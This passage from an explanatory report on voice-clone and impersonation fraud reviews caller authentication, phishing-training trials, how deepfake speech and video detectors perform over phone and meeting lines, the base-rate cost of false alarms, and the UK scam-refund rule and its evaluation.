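
### What an authenticated number proves

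Fraudsters can make a false number appear on the recipient's phone. To prevent this, the caller's telephone company can digitally sign a statement that the caller is entitled to use the number, and the recipient's company can check the signature. US telephone companies have had to do this on the internet-based parts of their networks since 2021.

Trust in the displayed caller number helps fraudsters. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* reports ten telephone phishing experiments on 3,000 people at a university, who had no warning. Faking the caller number significantly affected whether people revealed their Social Security numbers. Reliable caller authentication should remove that advantage, although the experiments didn't test it.

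But authenticating a phone number doesn't show who is using it. The Ferrari and Fideuram impostors wrote from unfamiliar numbers, so confirming that the numbers were genuine would not have exposed them. Email authentication has the same limitation. It can show that a message came from the company's domain, but it can't detect a hacked account, and a fraudster can register a similar-looking domain that passes.

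*CallShield* (2026) proposes authenticating callers with a secret key that both sides share. This would show that the caller has the key, which is stronger evidence of identity than a phone number, but someone who stole the phone might have the key too.

### Whether training helps

Training might help people remember to use checks that depend on their memory, but the best evidence is discouraging. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month experiment in which researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organization and chose at random who received training. They concluded that both annual courses and lessons built into the phishing exercises offered "limited value". Mirian told UC San Diego that the results suggest such training isn't effective in its current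 form.

The trial involved email, and the courses taught people to recognize fraud. Teaching an accounts clerk one habit, such as calling back before every payment to a new account, might work better, but there seems to be no controlled trial of call-backs.

### Detectors on real phone and video lines

Software that recognizes AI speech could warn people who don't think to check. But detectors struggle with unfamiliar voice generators, and King (2026) notes in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* that every detector will label some genuine speech as fake.

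The best detection products now make few errors on clean audio files. One round of Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* tested 16 detectors on 4,524 clips of real speech and commercial clones. The leading system missed 1.4% of the clones and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the real recordings, while all nine freely available detectors scored between 48% and 63%, where guessing would score 50%. In a later round with 28 systems, the leader reached 99.93% accuracy and 13 systems exceeded 95%. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), that leader's own paper, says Podonos has prepared telephone versions of the test but has published no results for them.

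Fake speech is harder to detect over the phone. In *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) had 80 people role-play genuine and fraudulent calls to a call center, using speech generators of their choice. With detectors set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine speech, the best all-round system caught 88.2% of the fakes fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. Detectors trained only on clean laboratory recordings did much worse on these calls. Adding speech that had passed through phone calls to the training data helped more than using a larger model.

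Meeting software causes similar problems, because it suppresses noise and compresses speech, which can remove the traces that a detector looks for. In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) sent real and fake speech through Zoom, WeChat, Telegram and four other services. For a detector trained on the original files, the equal error rate (the rate at the setting where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine speech wrongly flagged) rose from 5.4% on original files to 13.8% after transmission. Training on matched recordings from before and after transmission reduced the error rate on transmitted speech to 6.8%. Detectors trained on eight existing public collections had overall error rates of 34% to 50%, where 50% is no better than guessing.

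Distress calls may be even harder for detectors to judge, since *Too Emotional to Be Fake?* (2026) reports that changes of emotion within an utterance expose weaknesses in detectors. In *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), all 16 video detectors tested on one collection of conversations wrongly flagged real people more often when they were silent than when they were speaking. This could be a problem in meetings, where nearly everyone is usually silent.

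### Why false alarms matter

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank receives 100,000 calls a month and that ten of them use a cloned voice. The bank's detector catches 88% of clones, or about nine, and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls, or about 1,000. If staff spend five minutes checking each flagged call, they will work about 84 hours a month on 1,009 calls, of which only nine are fraudulent.

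In general, if a share *p* of calls are cloned, and the detector catches a share *d* of them and flags a share *f* of genuine calls, then

share of flagged calls that are cloned = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

| Genuine calls wrongly flagged | False alarms a month | Clones caught | Share of flagged calls that are cloned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

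Catching all ten clones instead of nine would barely change the first row, because nearly all the flagged calls would still be genuine. The table uses the same detection rate for every setting, but in practice the detector misses more clones at stricter settings.

The bank could do better by using the detector only on calls that request a payment to a new account. If 2,000 genuine calls a month make such a request, along with all ten fraudulent ones, a 1% false-alarm rate produces 20 false alarms and nine correct ones. Staff could call back all 29 customers. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) recommends using detectors this way, to prompt further checks and not as the sole basis for approving or blocking a payment.

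The porter's father has no staff to check a detector's warnings. If he receives 1,000 genuine calls a year, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about ten of them, quite possibly including one from his son. He might never receive a cloned call, and if he did, he would probably ignore a correct warning after a few false ones.

### Who pays

Call-backs and code words cost almost nothing, but families have to do the work and lose the money if they forget. Requiring a second approver takes up companies' staff time and slows payments. In the UK, banks have covered much of the loss from the fraud since October 2024, when the Payment Systems Regulator required them to refund people deceived into sending money. The sending and receiving banks split each refund equally, up to a total of £85,000 per claim, which gives receiving banks a reason to look for accounts that fraudsters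 use.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, estimates that the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Preventing scams and handling claims cost banks an extra £44–56 million a year. Banks refunded 65% of losses, up from 54%. For scams the rule covers, the PSR (2026) puts the share refunded at 88% between October 2024 and March 2026.

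The rule applied to all banks at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group. Losses fell most at the banks with the highest fraud rates beforehand, which is the best sign that the rule caused some of the fall. Some fraud may have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges. The figures include all scams that trick people into sending money, so they don't show the effect on impersonation or AI fraud. They also combine all the banks' controls, so they can't show how much payment delays contributed. Stronger controls made some payments more difficult, but the evaluation found little evidence of wider harm.

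The PSR has seen no sign that refunds have made people significantly less cautious. Only 24% of consumers know about the policy, so it has had little chance to change their behavior. Banks can also refuse claims from customers who didn't take enough care.

The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and some charities when they pay into UK accounts. It would not have covered a large company such as Arup, or a British parent who wired a ransom to Mexico, as Del Mastro did. It puts the whole cost on banks, although a telephone company may have carried the call and a cloning service may have made the voice. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the rules for December 2026.
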